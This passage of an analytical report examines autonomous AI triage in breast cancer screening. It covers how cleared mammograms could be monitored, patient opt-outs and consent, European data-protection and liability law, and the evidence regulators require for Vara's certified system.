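A second AI can check all 60,000 cleared examinations with little staff time. If it flagged 5% of them, a radiologist would have 3,000 to read, as many as in the random audit. If half of the 18 missed cancers were among those, the readings could uncover nine cancers instead of one. The rate of disagreement between the two systems would also be worth tracking daily, because an upgrade may affect them differently. The second system should come from a different company and be trained on different data. Even then, it can't reveal cancers that both systems score as normal, so the number it finds is a minimum.

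A programme can also select, say, 10% of women at random and have two radiologists read their examinations as if the AI were not there. If 100,000 women are screened and the AI clears 60,000 examinations, this group of 10,000 would have about 60 detectable cancers, of which the AI would have cleared only about two. The group is therefore no better than a random audit for measuring the miss rate, but unlike an audit it shows what ordinary double reading finds in the same months, on the same machines and in the same population. If detection falls equally among these women and the rest, the AI is probably not the cause. The programme can later compare interval cancers between the two groups, but it would have to run for years or cover a whole country to have enough cases.

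Cancer-registry linkage matches every cleared woman with later cancer diagnoses. It is the only method here that can count cancers no reader or software detected, and it needs no extra reading at first. But at the rate seen among low-scoring examinations in the Norwegian version comparison, the 60,000 women would have about 46 interval cancers even if radiologists had read every mammogram. Without those readings, the 18 cancers that radiologists would have found could raise the total to 64 at most. To identify which cancers they would have found, radiologists would have to review the old mammograms mixed with those of healthy women, without knowing which women developed cancer.

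Running a second AI on every cleared examination, along with a small random audit, is probably the best use of a limited number of readings. This could find some missed cancers in time for early treatment. Retained human reading and registry linkage are more useful for judging whether the whole arrangement is as safe as the programme believed, and they work best at national scale.

### What Vara has disclosed about ATMON

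The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026) reports that Vara credits the certification less to its AI model than to ATMON, its Autonomous-Triage Monitoring system. In the press release, Vara describes ATMON as a real-time system that monitors each site and sets its operating point. Vara says it tracks the machines, the recall rate, the detection rate, the health of the computer system and "daily performance signals". If a signal falls outside "defined limits", the site returns to full radiologist reading.

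This is a sensible design for sudden faults. ATMON could detect a new machine or a jump in scores within days, and returning examinations to radiologists is a safer first response than setting a new threshold. Vara compares autonomous triage to an autopilot that handles the stable part of a flight, with ATMON signalling when radiologists should take over. However, an autopilot's altitude is measured directly, while none of the signals Vara lists directly measures cancers among cleared examinations. The closest is the detection rate, which at a site of ordinary size responds too slowly to reveal anything but a very large loss.

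Vara's announcements leave out most of what a programme would need to judge how well ATMON works:

- the limits for each signal, and the period over which ATMON calculates it
- how often false alarms occur, and how large a fault could remain undetected
- whether anyone re-reads a sample of cleared examinations
- whether ATMON receives data on interval cancers
- what happens to women whom the AI cleared between the start of a fault and the alarm

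The company says that ATMON rests on seven years of monitoring every case in clinical use, beginning in Germany in 2019. That record is valuable, but radiologists were reading the examinations. *Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice* (Byng, Bunk and colleagues, 2022) is an early report of this monitoring. Over nine months, six German screening units read 23,453 examinations with AI support and 37,019 without it. After adjustment, the odds of detecting cancer were 11% higher with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 31% higher, so AI's effect on detection remained uncertain even after more than 60,000 examinations. Because both groups had human readers, the comparison also provides little evidence about the errors AI makes when it clears examinations alone.

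Vara could test ATMON by replaying its seven years of data as if the AI had been clearing examinations. It could then publish when ATMON would have raised an alarm, how many of those alarms were false, and how many cancers radiologists found among the examinations the AI would have cleared before each real alarm. These results would be better evidence of ATMON's reliability than the length of the record.

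### What the Royal College asks of hospitals

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) gives British hospitals monitoring duties separate from the manufacturer's post-market surveillance. Each hospital should name a person responsible for monitoring, keep a list of its AI products with their software versions, and compare the AI's results with a reference standard at regular intervals. Ideally that standard is pathology or the patient's final outcome, but it may be the radiologist's report.

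Hospitals should also track how often the AI and radiologists disagree. In the guidance's example, disagreement about collapsed lungs on chest X-rays rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, so the hospital reviews the cases and increases monitoring until it understands the cause. This rate can't be measured for mammograms that the AI clears alone, because no radiologist reads them. The guidance doesn't discuss autonomous reading, so a screening programme would have to arrange its own comparison, either by having radiologists read a sample of the cleared mammograms or by using a second AI.

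The College leaves the frequency of audits, the sample size and the alarm limits to each hospital's own governance meetings, in proportion to the clinical risk. This suits many AI products, particularly those that make errors often enough for a hospital to count. It suits autonomous triage less well, because a single site's audit might contain only one missed cancer every few years. The national programme should set the sample size and alarm limits for cleared mammograms, because it can pool the results. The College encourages hospitals to share their findings and uses a national registry to show which hospitals have the same product.

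The guidance is stronger on software changes. In one example, a hospital updated an AI product that measures small growths in the lungs, then ran the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions found different numbers of growths in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. The hospital could find these differences without knowing which version was right. A breast screening programme could run the same comparison with each update and have radiologists read every examination that only the new version clears.

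### Should a company monitor its own product?

Manufacturers have good reasons to be involved in monitoring. The law requires them to carry out post-market surveillance, they know the software best, and they can compare many sites at once. A company whose software is used in a dozen hospitals may recognise a fault caused by a machine upgrade before any one hospital has enough data. It can also build in an automatic stop, which works at night and doesn't depend on busy staff noticing a problem on a chart.

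But a company that monitors its own product also has an interest in the result. Each return to full radiologist reading takes away the saving that the customer paid for and may damage the company's reputation. If the company sets the operating point, the limits and the definition of a false alarm, it can make all three more lenient without outsiders being able to tell. Even honest engineers who believe in their software will tend to explain away a borderline alarm. The company can also overlook the same problems in monitoring the AI as it did in building it, because the same people decided what the AI should recognise and what ATMON should track.

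Kelly and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, call for independent platforms that monitor AI performance in real time. The Royal College advises hospitals to report incidents without depending on the manufacturer. It also suggests they ask suppliers how they detect drift, whether they re-test after updates, and whether they tell customers about incidents at other sites. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mentions the American Mammography Quality Standards Act as a possible model. Its ongoing reviews of mammography providers cover equipment, staff, image quality and working practices, and similar reviews could include the AI and its alarm limits.

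The company should probably watch the fast signals and operate the automatic stop, while the screening programme measures missed cancers. The programme should choose the audited examinations, employ the readers, link the results to the cancer registry and approve any change to the limits. It should also be able to return a site to radiologists even if the company's system has raised no alarm. Scotland's eye-screening programme already runs its own checks on the software it uses, so this division of work is practical.

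The programme can only do this if it has the data. The Next Web found different figures in Vara's own documents for its share of German breast screening (roughly 50%, more than 50% and more than 60%) and for its monthly volume (over 150,000 and over 250,000 examinations). These differences show why a programme should be able to recalculate a supplier's numbers, though they have no bearing on how well ATMON works.

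A screening programme must also keep its monitoring data long enough to investigate missed cancers. The platform in the FAMOS study stored raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers collected one site's data after that period, so they could no longer re-analyse its image quality or AI results. Interval cancers take years to appear. To find out why the AI cleared a woman with cancer, a programme will need her images, her score, the threshold and the software versions from the day she was screened.

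## What can patients refuse, and who answers for a missed cancer?

A programme that keeps a woman's images and AI score for years, so that it can trace a missed cancer, uses her data for more than her own result, and she may object to that. She may also object to any AI reading of her mammogram, or accept AI only if a person looks too. Most studies have combined the first two refusals, and none has had to offer the third, because radiologists read every examination in them.

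### Refusing data use and refusing AI

People in England can register a National Data Opt-Out, which keeps their confidential health records out of research and planning but does not stop AI from reading their mammograms. In EDITH, the British trial, the opt-out only prevents researchers from collecting a woman's data, according to University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). To refuse AI, she has to contact the screening centre or tell the staff at her appointment. Someone who registered years ago could easily think she had already refused.

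The national opt-out also covers only identifiable information, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026), so it does not apply to anonymised images.

EDITH's own opt-out has the opposite problem, because it removes both AI and data collection. The opt-out in LIBRA, an earlier British trial, did the same, as Kheiron's *LIBRA Participant Information Sheet* (2022) shows. A woman can't ask for two human readers and still let researchers count her result. Researchers therefore can't find out whether the women who refused fared differently, because they lose those women's results.

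### Opt-in, opt-out and notice

With opt-in consent, the programme goes ahead only if a woman agrees, usually by signing a form. With an opt-out, it tells her what it plans and goes ahead unless she objects. With notice alone, it tells her the plan but gives her no choice.

| Study | How women could refuse | What the refusal covered |
|---|---|---|
| AITIC (Córdoba) | By not signing the consent form | The whole trial |
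| MASAI (Sweden) | Opt-out, explained with the screening invitation | The whole trial |
| GEMINI (Scotland) | Opt-out, explained with the invitation | The evaluation, including AI reading |
| Google's NHS study | Opt-out, explained in a leaflet | Use of her data, including her images |
| EDITH (UK) | Opt-out, explained with the invitation | AI reading and use of her data |

In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists, not patients, chose whether to use the AI viewer, and the software scored every examination either way. De Vries and colleagues note that AI is already part of routine screening in Denmark's capital region. Patients there have no trial to opt out of, so any right to a reading without AI has to come from the programme's own rules or from general law.

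Opt-in respects individual choice best but loses many participants. *The influence of mammogram acquisition* describes an American study that invited 38,883 eligible women when they were due for a mammogram. Only 51% gave written consent. Those who consented were more likely than the others to have a family history of breast cancer (19% against 16%) and to have had at least seven mammograms since 1986 (47% against 38%). Evidence from this group would over-represent women who attend screening regularly.

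Much of the loss may come from the paperwork. In an American trial that compared yearly screening with screening based on risk, 22,736 of the 77,754 women who registered online never completed the consent process. Many of them probably had no objection to the trial, since they had signed up voluntarily. *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening* reports that the share who completed the process rose from 52% in 2017 to 78% in 2023, as the team added email reminders, clearer instructions and simpler navigation.

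### How EDITH works

EDITH began inviting women in Cambridge in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three ways of reading:

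- two human readers without AI
- one human reader, with AI in place of the second
- triage, in which AI sends low-scoring examinations to one human reader and high-scoring ones to two.

Disagreements go to arbitration, and examinations with very high scores in the triage group do too. Each centre uses one randomly chosen AI product. The team wants to know whether AI finds at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Patient representatives helped set the recall limit.

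The information sheet tells women that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. That is true of recalls, but if one expert and the AI both classify an examination as normal, no second person has to look at it. A woman could easily take the sentence to mean that two people will always see her images, and she will not know which group she is in.

EDITH will record how many women opt out and any reasons they are willing to give. Its team also asked for views on the opt-out beforehand. Breast Cancer Now's *A survey about using AI in breast cancer screening* asked whether people would be happy for the researchers to send patient data to the AI without asking for each woman's consent.

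### Why do so few women opt out?

In GEMINI, 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out. In Google's NHS study, 43 opted out. Kelly and colleagues recorded 10,878 cases in that study, so the opt-out rate was probably about 0.4%.

These women had little reason to refuse. In GEMINI, two people still read every mammogram and the AI could only prompt a further look. In Google's study the AI had no effect on care, so the 43 women were mainly refusing the use of their data. Imperial College London's *AIMS Part C Detailed Information Leaflet*, which women received, describes the choice that way. Neither study removed the human reader, so neither shows how many women would refuse to have their mammograms read by AI alone.

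The number of women who opt out may also be low because of inertia or ignorance. In the American risk-based trial, many women who chose to join did not finish enrolling, and under an opt-out the same inertia keeps women in.

Some patients may not know there is anything to refuse. England's National Data Guardian, the official adviser on the confidentiality of health data, tested explanations of how the NHS uses patient records (*NDG annual report 2024 25*, 2025). Many participants had little spontaneous interest in the subject and were unlikely to read longer material. EDITH's information sheet is ten pages long, and women reach it through a link in their invitation letter. The same office explains in *Can communications create reasonable expectations about uses of health and care data?* that people generally support using data for public benefit, but many are unaware that it happens and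 may be surprised to find out.

A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence of acceptance. A programme could ask a random sample of women who didn't opt out whether they knew that AI might read their mammogram and whether they minded. With 300 answers, it could estimate the share who knew to within about 6 percentage points. Interviewing only women who opted out would miss any who didn't know about the AI.

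Some women who dislike AI may skip screening instead of opting out of AI. About 70% of the 2.75 million women invited by the NHS in 2024/25 attended, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. If distrust of AI lowered attendance by one percentage point, 27,500 fewer women would attend. At the detection rate in Google's British data, about 8 per 1,000, screening would find some 220 fewer cancers a year. If AI cleared mammograms as safely as PRAIM's figures suggest, it would miss about 190 cancers a year that radiologists would have found. Both estimates are rough, but public trust could affect the number of cancers found as much as the clearing threshold does. Programmes should therefore monitor attendance as well as opt-outs.

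### What women think of AI reading alone

Surveys find far more opposition than the opt-out counts suggest. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports the answers of 1,534 patients at a breast clinic in 2024. Of these, 61% agreed to a radiologist and AI reading their mammogram together, but 67% disagreed with AI being the only reader, and 66% would prefer a radiologist even if AI proved more accurate. The clinic was for people with symptoms, and about a quarter of the patients had already had breast cancer, so they may have been more worried than women at routine screening.

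Women at routine screening in Italy had similar views. *Patients’ Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a review, describes a 2021 survey by Pesapane and colleagues. Of the women who responded, 88% viewed AI in screening positively, but 94% thought a radiologist should always read the mammogram too.

Opinions vary between countries. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* found that most of the Serbian women interviewed wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any help from AI. It also summarises a British survey in which women most supported using AI as an aid or to replace one reader, and least supported using it for triage. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* (Omori, Basnayake and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Swedish study found strong support even for fully autonomous AI.

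Omori and colleagues interviewed 26 Australian women and classed 21 of them as either enthusiastic about AI or willing to use it as a practical tool. Some of the enthusiasts liked the idea of a second opinion. One said that two heads are better than one, whether the second is a human or a computer. Another had received a cancer diagnosis within a year of an all-clear, and wished AI had read her earlier mammogram alongside a radiologist. Autonomous triage would remove the second opinion these women liked, because AI would read some mammograms without a radiologist.

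Some opposition comes from misunderstanding. *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* found that women often imagined AI replacing the radiographer, who positions them and takes the X-ray. Clearer information might change their minds, but it won't persuade everyone, since the three most wary women in Omori and colleagues' study tended to know more about AI than the others.

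People asked about AI as the "sole reader" may also imagine software deciding every case, including the difficult ones. Autonomous triage is a narrower proposal, and women should know how many cancers the AI would miss and how many needless recalls it would prevent before they judge it. A survey that included these numbers would be a much better guide to how many women would refuse.

### What refusals do to the evidence

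The 93 women who opted out of GEMINI would have had about one screen-detected cancer between them, too few to change the study's averages. Failed image transfers and the AI's exclusion rules together removed 6,252 women, 67 for every one who opted out.

But refusals may be concentrated in particular groups. In a study of GEMINI's size, a group that makes up 1% of women has about 174 members. If most of the 93 refusals came from that group, about half its members would have opted out, but the overall opt-out rate would still be 0.5%. Programmes should therefore publish opt-out rates by age, ethnicity and deprivation wherever this wouldn't identify anyone.

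Researchers can also exclude women who never refused. In the main part of their study, which used past examinations, Kelly and colleagues left out women without cancer who had no later screen to confirm that they were cancer-free. They acknowledge that this may have removed underserved women who could not attend regularly.

Women who opt out can't serve as a control group for those who stay in, because they selected themselves and their risk of cancer may differ. There are also too few of them. At Britain's interval cancer rate of about 2.9 per 1,000, there was a one in four chance of even one interval cancer among the 93 women who refused in GEMINI. A fair comparison needs women randomly assigned to human reading, as in EDITH.

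The National Data Opt-Out creates a different problem for monitoring. If 5% of EDITH's women had opted out, AI might read the mammograms of up to 22,000 of them in the two AI groups, but the trial would not count the cancers that AI missed in these women. Random assignment should still keep the comparison between groups fair. The problem would be greater for a programme that had stopped human reading, because its registry checks might leave out women whom AI alone had cleared. The National Data Guardian describes the same difficulty with NHS patient surveys, whose organisers cannot see who has opted out and so cannot correct for the missing patients.

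### Keeping readers for women who refuse

A person has to read the mammograms of women who refuse AI. Kelly and colleagues point out that a programme needs human second readers anyway, because AI can't process every examination. The number of readers needed depends on how many women refuse.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, AI alone clears 60% of examinations, and two radiologists read the rest. The radiologists do 80,000 readings instead of 200,000. If 0.5% of women refuse to have AI as the only reader, radiologists do 600 more readings, which barely reduces the saving. If 67% refuse, as the clinic survey might suggest, they do 80,400 more, and two-thirds of the saving disappears.

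Offering one human reader alongside the AI instead would halve the additional work, to 40,200 readings in the second case, and many women say they prefer this arrangement. Women who refuse AI altogether would still need two human readers.

The right to refuse is worth little if refusing means waiting weeks for a result. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, told LBC that more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. A programme that lets its staff shrink as AI takes over may no longer be able to honour refusals.

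### Is it research or quality improvement?

Health services constantly check and adjust their own work, usually without asking each patient for consent. This is called quality improvement, or service evaluation when the aim is only to measure how a service performs. Research aims to produce knowledge for use elsewhere, and usually needs ethics committee approval and some form of consent. Using routine data to justify giving AI more autonomy has features of both quality improvement and research.

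Whether a study is classed as research or as service evaluation can be a poor guide to its risk, as GEMINI and Google's study show. The local governance team classed GEMINI as a service evaluation that didn't need ethical approval, although its AI led to 55 additional recalls. Google's study, whose AI had no effect on anyone's care, went through as research, with ethics approval and permission under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which allows the use of confidential patient information without consent for approved purposes. GEMINI's ethical review was lighter, but it did have other safeguards, including approval from the official responsible for patient confidentiality and an opt-out for women.

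Those who favour treating monitoring as quality improvement can argue that a programme has a duty to count its errors. Every woman benefits from that count, and incomplete data could hide harm to the women missing from them. If a programme asked for opt-in consent and half the women did not respond, its figures on missed cancers would be less precise and less representative.

The other side can point to an earlier dispute about NHS data. In 2015 and 2016 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google DeepMind 1.6 million identifiable patient records to test Streams, an app for detecting kidney injury. In *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use*, Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, called the use well-intentioned but questioned its legal basis. ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS* quotes her conclusion that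 the purpose was to test the app, not to provide direct care. Testing a product doesn't count as care just because doctors will later use the product to treat patients. By the same reasoning, a company that collects screening results to win approval for more autonomy for its AI is testing a product, even if the hospital also learns something useful.

The boundary of direct care remains unclear even for ordinary quality checks. In July 2025, National Data Guardian officials were still discussing with the NHS how using patient data to check the quality of cancer screening fits the definition.

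A better dividing line is whether the activity exposes women to a new risk. Counting the AI's errors while radiologists read every examination adds almost no risk, so clear notice and an opt-out from data use should be enough. Removing the human reader for the first time, to learn whether it is safe, exposes women to a risk of unknown size. That is research, even if the hospital calls it something else, and it needs independent ethical review and an easy way for women to keep a human reader. Once the evidence has been gathered and the programme adopts the practice, it becomes ordinary care, but the programme should still tell women who or what read their mammograms.

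### One woman's risk and everyone's gain

In PRAIM, about one in 5,800 women whose examinations the software tagged normal had a cancer that radiologists found. If nobody had read those examinations, these women's cancers would have been missed at that screening, for a saving that mostly benefited others. Doctors normally owe a patient their best judgement about her own case, and offering her less because the average result is good enough is hard to reconcile with that duty.

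However, the women whom AI clears also stand to gain. About 1 in 85 women with a normal tag were recalled, and almost none of those recalled had cancer. Many women might reasonably accept a 1 in 5,800 risk of a delayed diagnosis to avoid a 1 in 85 chance of a needless recall. Others would not, depending on how they weigh a false alarm against a missed cancer. This difference between women is the best argument for letting them refuse, especially while few do and the burden on everyone else is small.

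The case for the programme also depends on how it uses the radiologists' time it saves. If they spend that time reading difficult mammograms more carefully or shortening waits for women with symptoms, other patients' health benefits in return for the risk. The women who bear that risk have a stronger complaint if the programme only cuts its budget.

### European limits on automated decisions

European data-protection law may turn this choice into a legal requirement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, if they have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A normal result that no human has checked is clearly automated, but it is less clear whether its effect is significant. A manufacturer could argue that the result changes nothing for a healthy woman. But the law also has to cover a woman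 with cancer, who could answer that the decision stopped further investigation for two years.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. A screening programme therefore could not safely avoid the rule by having a radiologist sign a list of AI results without looking at the images. The court also treated Article 22 as a ban in principle that applies even if nobody has objected.

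Article 22's exceptions are narrow for health data. The person must give explicit consent, or the decision must rest on a law that serves a substantial public interest and includes suitable safeguards. If Article 22 applies to autonomous triage, an opt-out alone is not enough, because silence after an invitation letter is not explicit consent. A programme would need either each woman's explicit consent or such a law. A law is more practical for a national programme, because requiring women to opt in loses many of them, and it could include a right to a human reading.

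British law has moved away from the EU's. Healthcare Management's *AI, data privacy and UK health* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the general rule on automated decisions but keeps stricter conditions for significant decisions that use health data.

### Who is liable when no clinician saw the image?

When a radiologist misses a cancer, a court usually asks whether a competent colleague could have made the same decision. With autonomous triage, no radiologist saw the image, so the court has no such decision to judge, and liability depends on what went wrong.

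| What went wrong | Who would probably answer for it | Main difficulty for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| The AI missed a visible cancer while working as specified | Possibly nobody | The manufacturer had disclosed that it misses some cancers |
| An update made the AI less accurate | The manufacturer | She needs records from both versions |
| The programme used an unapproved machine or threshold | The programme | The company may have set the threshold |
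| Staff ignored a monitoring alarm | The programme or hospital | The company may hold the alarm records |
| A radiologist dismissed an examination that the AI had flagged | The radiologist's employer, and perhaps the radiologist | Cancers look more obvious in hindsight |

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes claims against manufacturers easier. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that their own updates introduce. Versions of Vara's system that reached the market before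 9 December 2026 would come under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

Even the new directive may not help in the first case in the table, which could be the most common. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Suppose a regulator has accepted that an AI will wrongly clear 2 women with cancer in every 10,000. A missed cancer would not then prove a defect, because the AI may be performing as promised. The woman would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed her treatment or her chances.

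In the Italian survey, 52% of the women thought that software developers and radiologists shared responsibility for the AI's errors. But under autonomous triage, a radiologist who never saw the image can hardly share responsibility for reading it. The clinical leader who approved the system may still be responsible for that decision, for example if the evidence for it came from a different type of machine.

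It would be fairest for the programme to compensate the woman first and then recover the money from the manufacturer if the product was at fault. The programme decided to remove the reader and benefits from the saving. It can also use its contract with the manufacturer to obtain the records. A woman with cancer should not have to work out whether a threshold, an update or a scanner caused the error.

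A compensation scheme would work better than a lawsuit for errors that are nobody's fault. Sweden and Denmark already compensate some patients without proof of negligence. Broadly, the test is whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the harm. A panel of radiologists can apply that test to a mammogram that no radiologist read at the time, if they review it without knowing the outcome. A programme could fund the scheme with the money it saves on reading.

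### Telling a woman about a missed cancer

In GEMINI, when a woman came back for tests because of the AI, a clinician explained that it had found an area that needed checking. A woman whom AI wrongly clears has no such appointment, so she may learn of the error only after she is diagnosed with cancer, if anyone tells her.

The EDITH trial will follow women for years to count the cancers missed in each group. According to its information sheet, it will publish the results and display them in clinics, but the sheet does not mention telling the women whose cancers were missed. That may be acceptable in a trial where human readers share every decision and hospitals have their own rules on disclosure, but it would not be in a programme where some results come from AI alone.

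British screening services already review interval cancers and grade the original reading as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory. They could use the same grades for mammograms that AI cleared, as long as they judge the AI by what a radiologist should have seen. If they judged it by its approved error rate, they could grade every miss within that rate as satisfactory. England's legal duty of candour requires health services to tell patients about certain harmful incidents, but a screening programme could too easily decide that an expected error is not an incident. If a woman develops an interval cancer after AI cleared her mammogram, the programme should tell her that no human had read it, offer her the result of the review, and explain how to claim compensation.

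A programme may also discover a possible miss before the woman has any symptoms. If it tests a new version of the AI on last year's cleared mammograms, the new version will flag some that the old one passed. Some of these women may have cancers that doctors could treat now, so a radiologist should read the flagged mammograms promptly. The programme should call back any woman who needs tests, even if she has refused to let researchers use her data, because finding her cancer is part of her care.

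## What evidence do regulators and screening authorities require?

Even if every woman agreed to it, a programme would need three permissions before AI could clear mammograms alone. A device regulator must let the manufacturer sell the software for that purpose, the programme's rules must allow a mammogram to have no human reader, and a health service or insurer must agree to pay for it. Vara's certificate of September 2026 gives only the first permission, and only for Europe.

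| Country | Who permits sale | Who permits use in screening | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A certification body, under EU law | The Federal Joint Committee, and doctors and insurers by contract | Statutory health insurers |
| United Kingdom | The same, because Great Britain accepts European certificates | Health ministers, on the advice of the UK National Screening Committee | The NHS |
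| United States | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Congress, through mammography law | Medicare and private insurers |

A device regulator asks whether the product does what the manufacturer claims at an acceptable risk. A screening authority asks whether women would be better off with the product than with the current readers, and a payer asks whether the benefit is worth the cost. A product can satisfy the regulator with little evidence on the other two questions.

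### What a Class IIb certificate requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Diagnostic software normally belongs in Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk, if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery. It moves up to Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

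Grand Challenge, an online register of medical imaging AI, lists Vara's mammography software in Class IIb. The Next Web reports that the company's earlier certifications also followed the Class IIb route, so the class did not change when Vara gained permission to leave out the radiologist. There is a case for putting autonomous triage in Class III, because a missed breast cancer can kill. In Class III, the manufacturer would normally have had to run a clinical investigation of the device and publish a summary of its safety and performance, neither of which Class IIb requires.

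An organisation called a notified body checks the device. A national authority appoints it, but the manufacturer chooses which one to use and pays its fees. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical file, which includes the manufacturer's own review of the evidence, called a clinical evaluation. Under European guidance for software, the manufacturer should show that the output has a valid link to the disease, that the software processes its input accurately, and that the results are clinically useful in the intended patients.

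The MDR sets no minimum sensitivity or non-inferiority margin and does not require a randomised trial. The manufacturer proposes and justifies how much evidence is enough, and the notified body accepts or rejects the argument. This flexibility suits a law that covers devices from bandages to heart valves, but it leaves the number of cancers an autonomous system may miss in Europe to negotiation between the manufacturer and the notified body.

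The manufacturer has two main duties after sale. Under post-market surveillance, it collects complaints, incidents and performance data, and for a Class IIb device it writes a safety report at least once a year. The report goes to the notified body, and to national authorities if they ask for it. Under post-market clinical follow-up, the manufacturer gathers new clinical data to check whether its original claims hold up in use. A count of interval cancers among women the AI had cleared would belong in this follow-up. But the law does not require this count, and a follow-up plan can also rely on user feedback and published literature.

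Manufacturers must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A missed cancer may not count as one, because the legal definition of an incident centres on malfunctions, declining performance and faulty instructions. If a manufacturer has declared that its AI misses 2 cancers in every 10,000 cleared examinations, it can argue that any single miss is within the declared performance. Only a rise in the miss rate would then reveal a fault, and the manufacturer would have to be counting missed cancers to notice it.

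### Three certificates in eleven months

On 15 October 2025, Vara (2025) announced that it had received a certificate for AI as an independent second reader in both screening and diagnostic work. In another account of this certificate, Vara (2025) wrote that PRAIM "is what made approval for independent second reading possible". Vara (2026) announced a certificate for its tomosynthesis AI on 10 June 2026, and the certificate for autonomous triage followed on 2 September. The triage certificate covers only organised screening, and Vara describes PRAIM as "an important evidence base" for it.

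PRAIM tested neither independent second reading nor autonomous triage, since two radiologists read every examination. Vara has therefore twice cited PRAIM to support using fewer human readers than the study had. PRAIM's count of cancers in examinations tagged normal is still relevant to triage, but Vara funded the study and the count leaves out interval cancers. The Next Web also points out the mismatch, but adds that it does not make the certification unsound. The notified body may have seen further analyses.

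Several facts that a screening programme would want are not public:

- the share of examinations that the AI may clear, and the rate of missed cancers that the notified body accepted
- which version of the AI the certificate covers, and how it compares with the versions in PRAIM, which ended before Vara launched a model that uses up to three earlier screening rounds
- whether autonomous triage extends to tomosynthesis, which looked riskier to clear in the Córdoba trial
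- what clinical follow-up Vara must carry out, and when it must report interval cancers
- which notified body issued the certificate.

The last of these, the notified body's identity, matters least because its number must appear beside the CE mark on the product. Some companies also disclose it voluntarily. Bot Image (2025), which makes AI for prostate scans, named its notified body and the part of the MDR under which it was assessed. The other four matter more, but Vara can keep them private because the MDR does not require a public summary for Class IIb devices.

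On the day of the announcement, Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote that the certificate "enables broader prospective research on autonomous systems". Research does become easier, because the MDR places fewer requirements on studies that use a certified product for its certified purpose. But Vara received permission to sell its system before prospective research had tested it in autonomous use, so a programme that adopted it now would be supplying that research.

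### Can automated monitoring count as human oversight?

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, guard against automation bias, reverse or ignore its output, and stop it.

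These duties do not yet bind Vara. The Next Web reports that the EU has deferred them for medical devices until 2 August 2028. The Article 72 duty to monitor AI after sale should start on the same date, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice*. Vara's press release correctly states that the Act "will require" human oversight, while Muff's post describes it as already required. The September certificate falls under the MDR, so it does not show that ATMON, Vara's monitoring system, satisfies the AI Act. The Act largely exempts products already on sale when the duties begin, until their makers significantly change the design. The European Commission has also proposed to keep the high-risk label for medical AI but remove most of the duties that come with it, including human oversight.

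If Article 14 takes effect as written, it probably won't require a radiologist to read every examination. The article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people from biometric data, but it has no such rule for medical devices. It also requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy, which leaves room for people to supervise the system as a whole instead of checking each result.

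Automated monitoring alone is unlikely to be enough, because Article 14 requires human oversight. Hospitals and other users must also, under the Act, assign that oversight to named individuals with the training and authority for it. These individuals could use ATMON to do the job. A radiologist would have most of the powers that Article 14 lists if they received ATMON's signals and could open any cleared examination, reverse a normal result and stop the system.

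She would, however, lack a reason to reverse any particular result, because ATMON's signals describe a site rather than an individual woman. They can prompt her to stop the system, but they can't show which cleared examination contains a cancer. A legal dispute would depend on whether this counts as "effective" oversight. Having radiologists re-read a sample of cleared examinations would strengthen the case that it does, because people would then be checking some of the AI's decisions as well as its statistics. *Guiding AI in radiology* (2025), a statement by the European Society of Radiology, makes recommendations to policymakers on several parts of the Act, including human oversight.

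### The American routes to market

American law also sorts devices by risk, into Classes I, II and III. A new product can reach the market in three main ways. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) explains that under the 510(k) route, a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predicate and pose low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for Class III devices and requires the company to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence on its own product.

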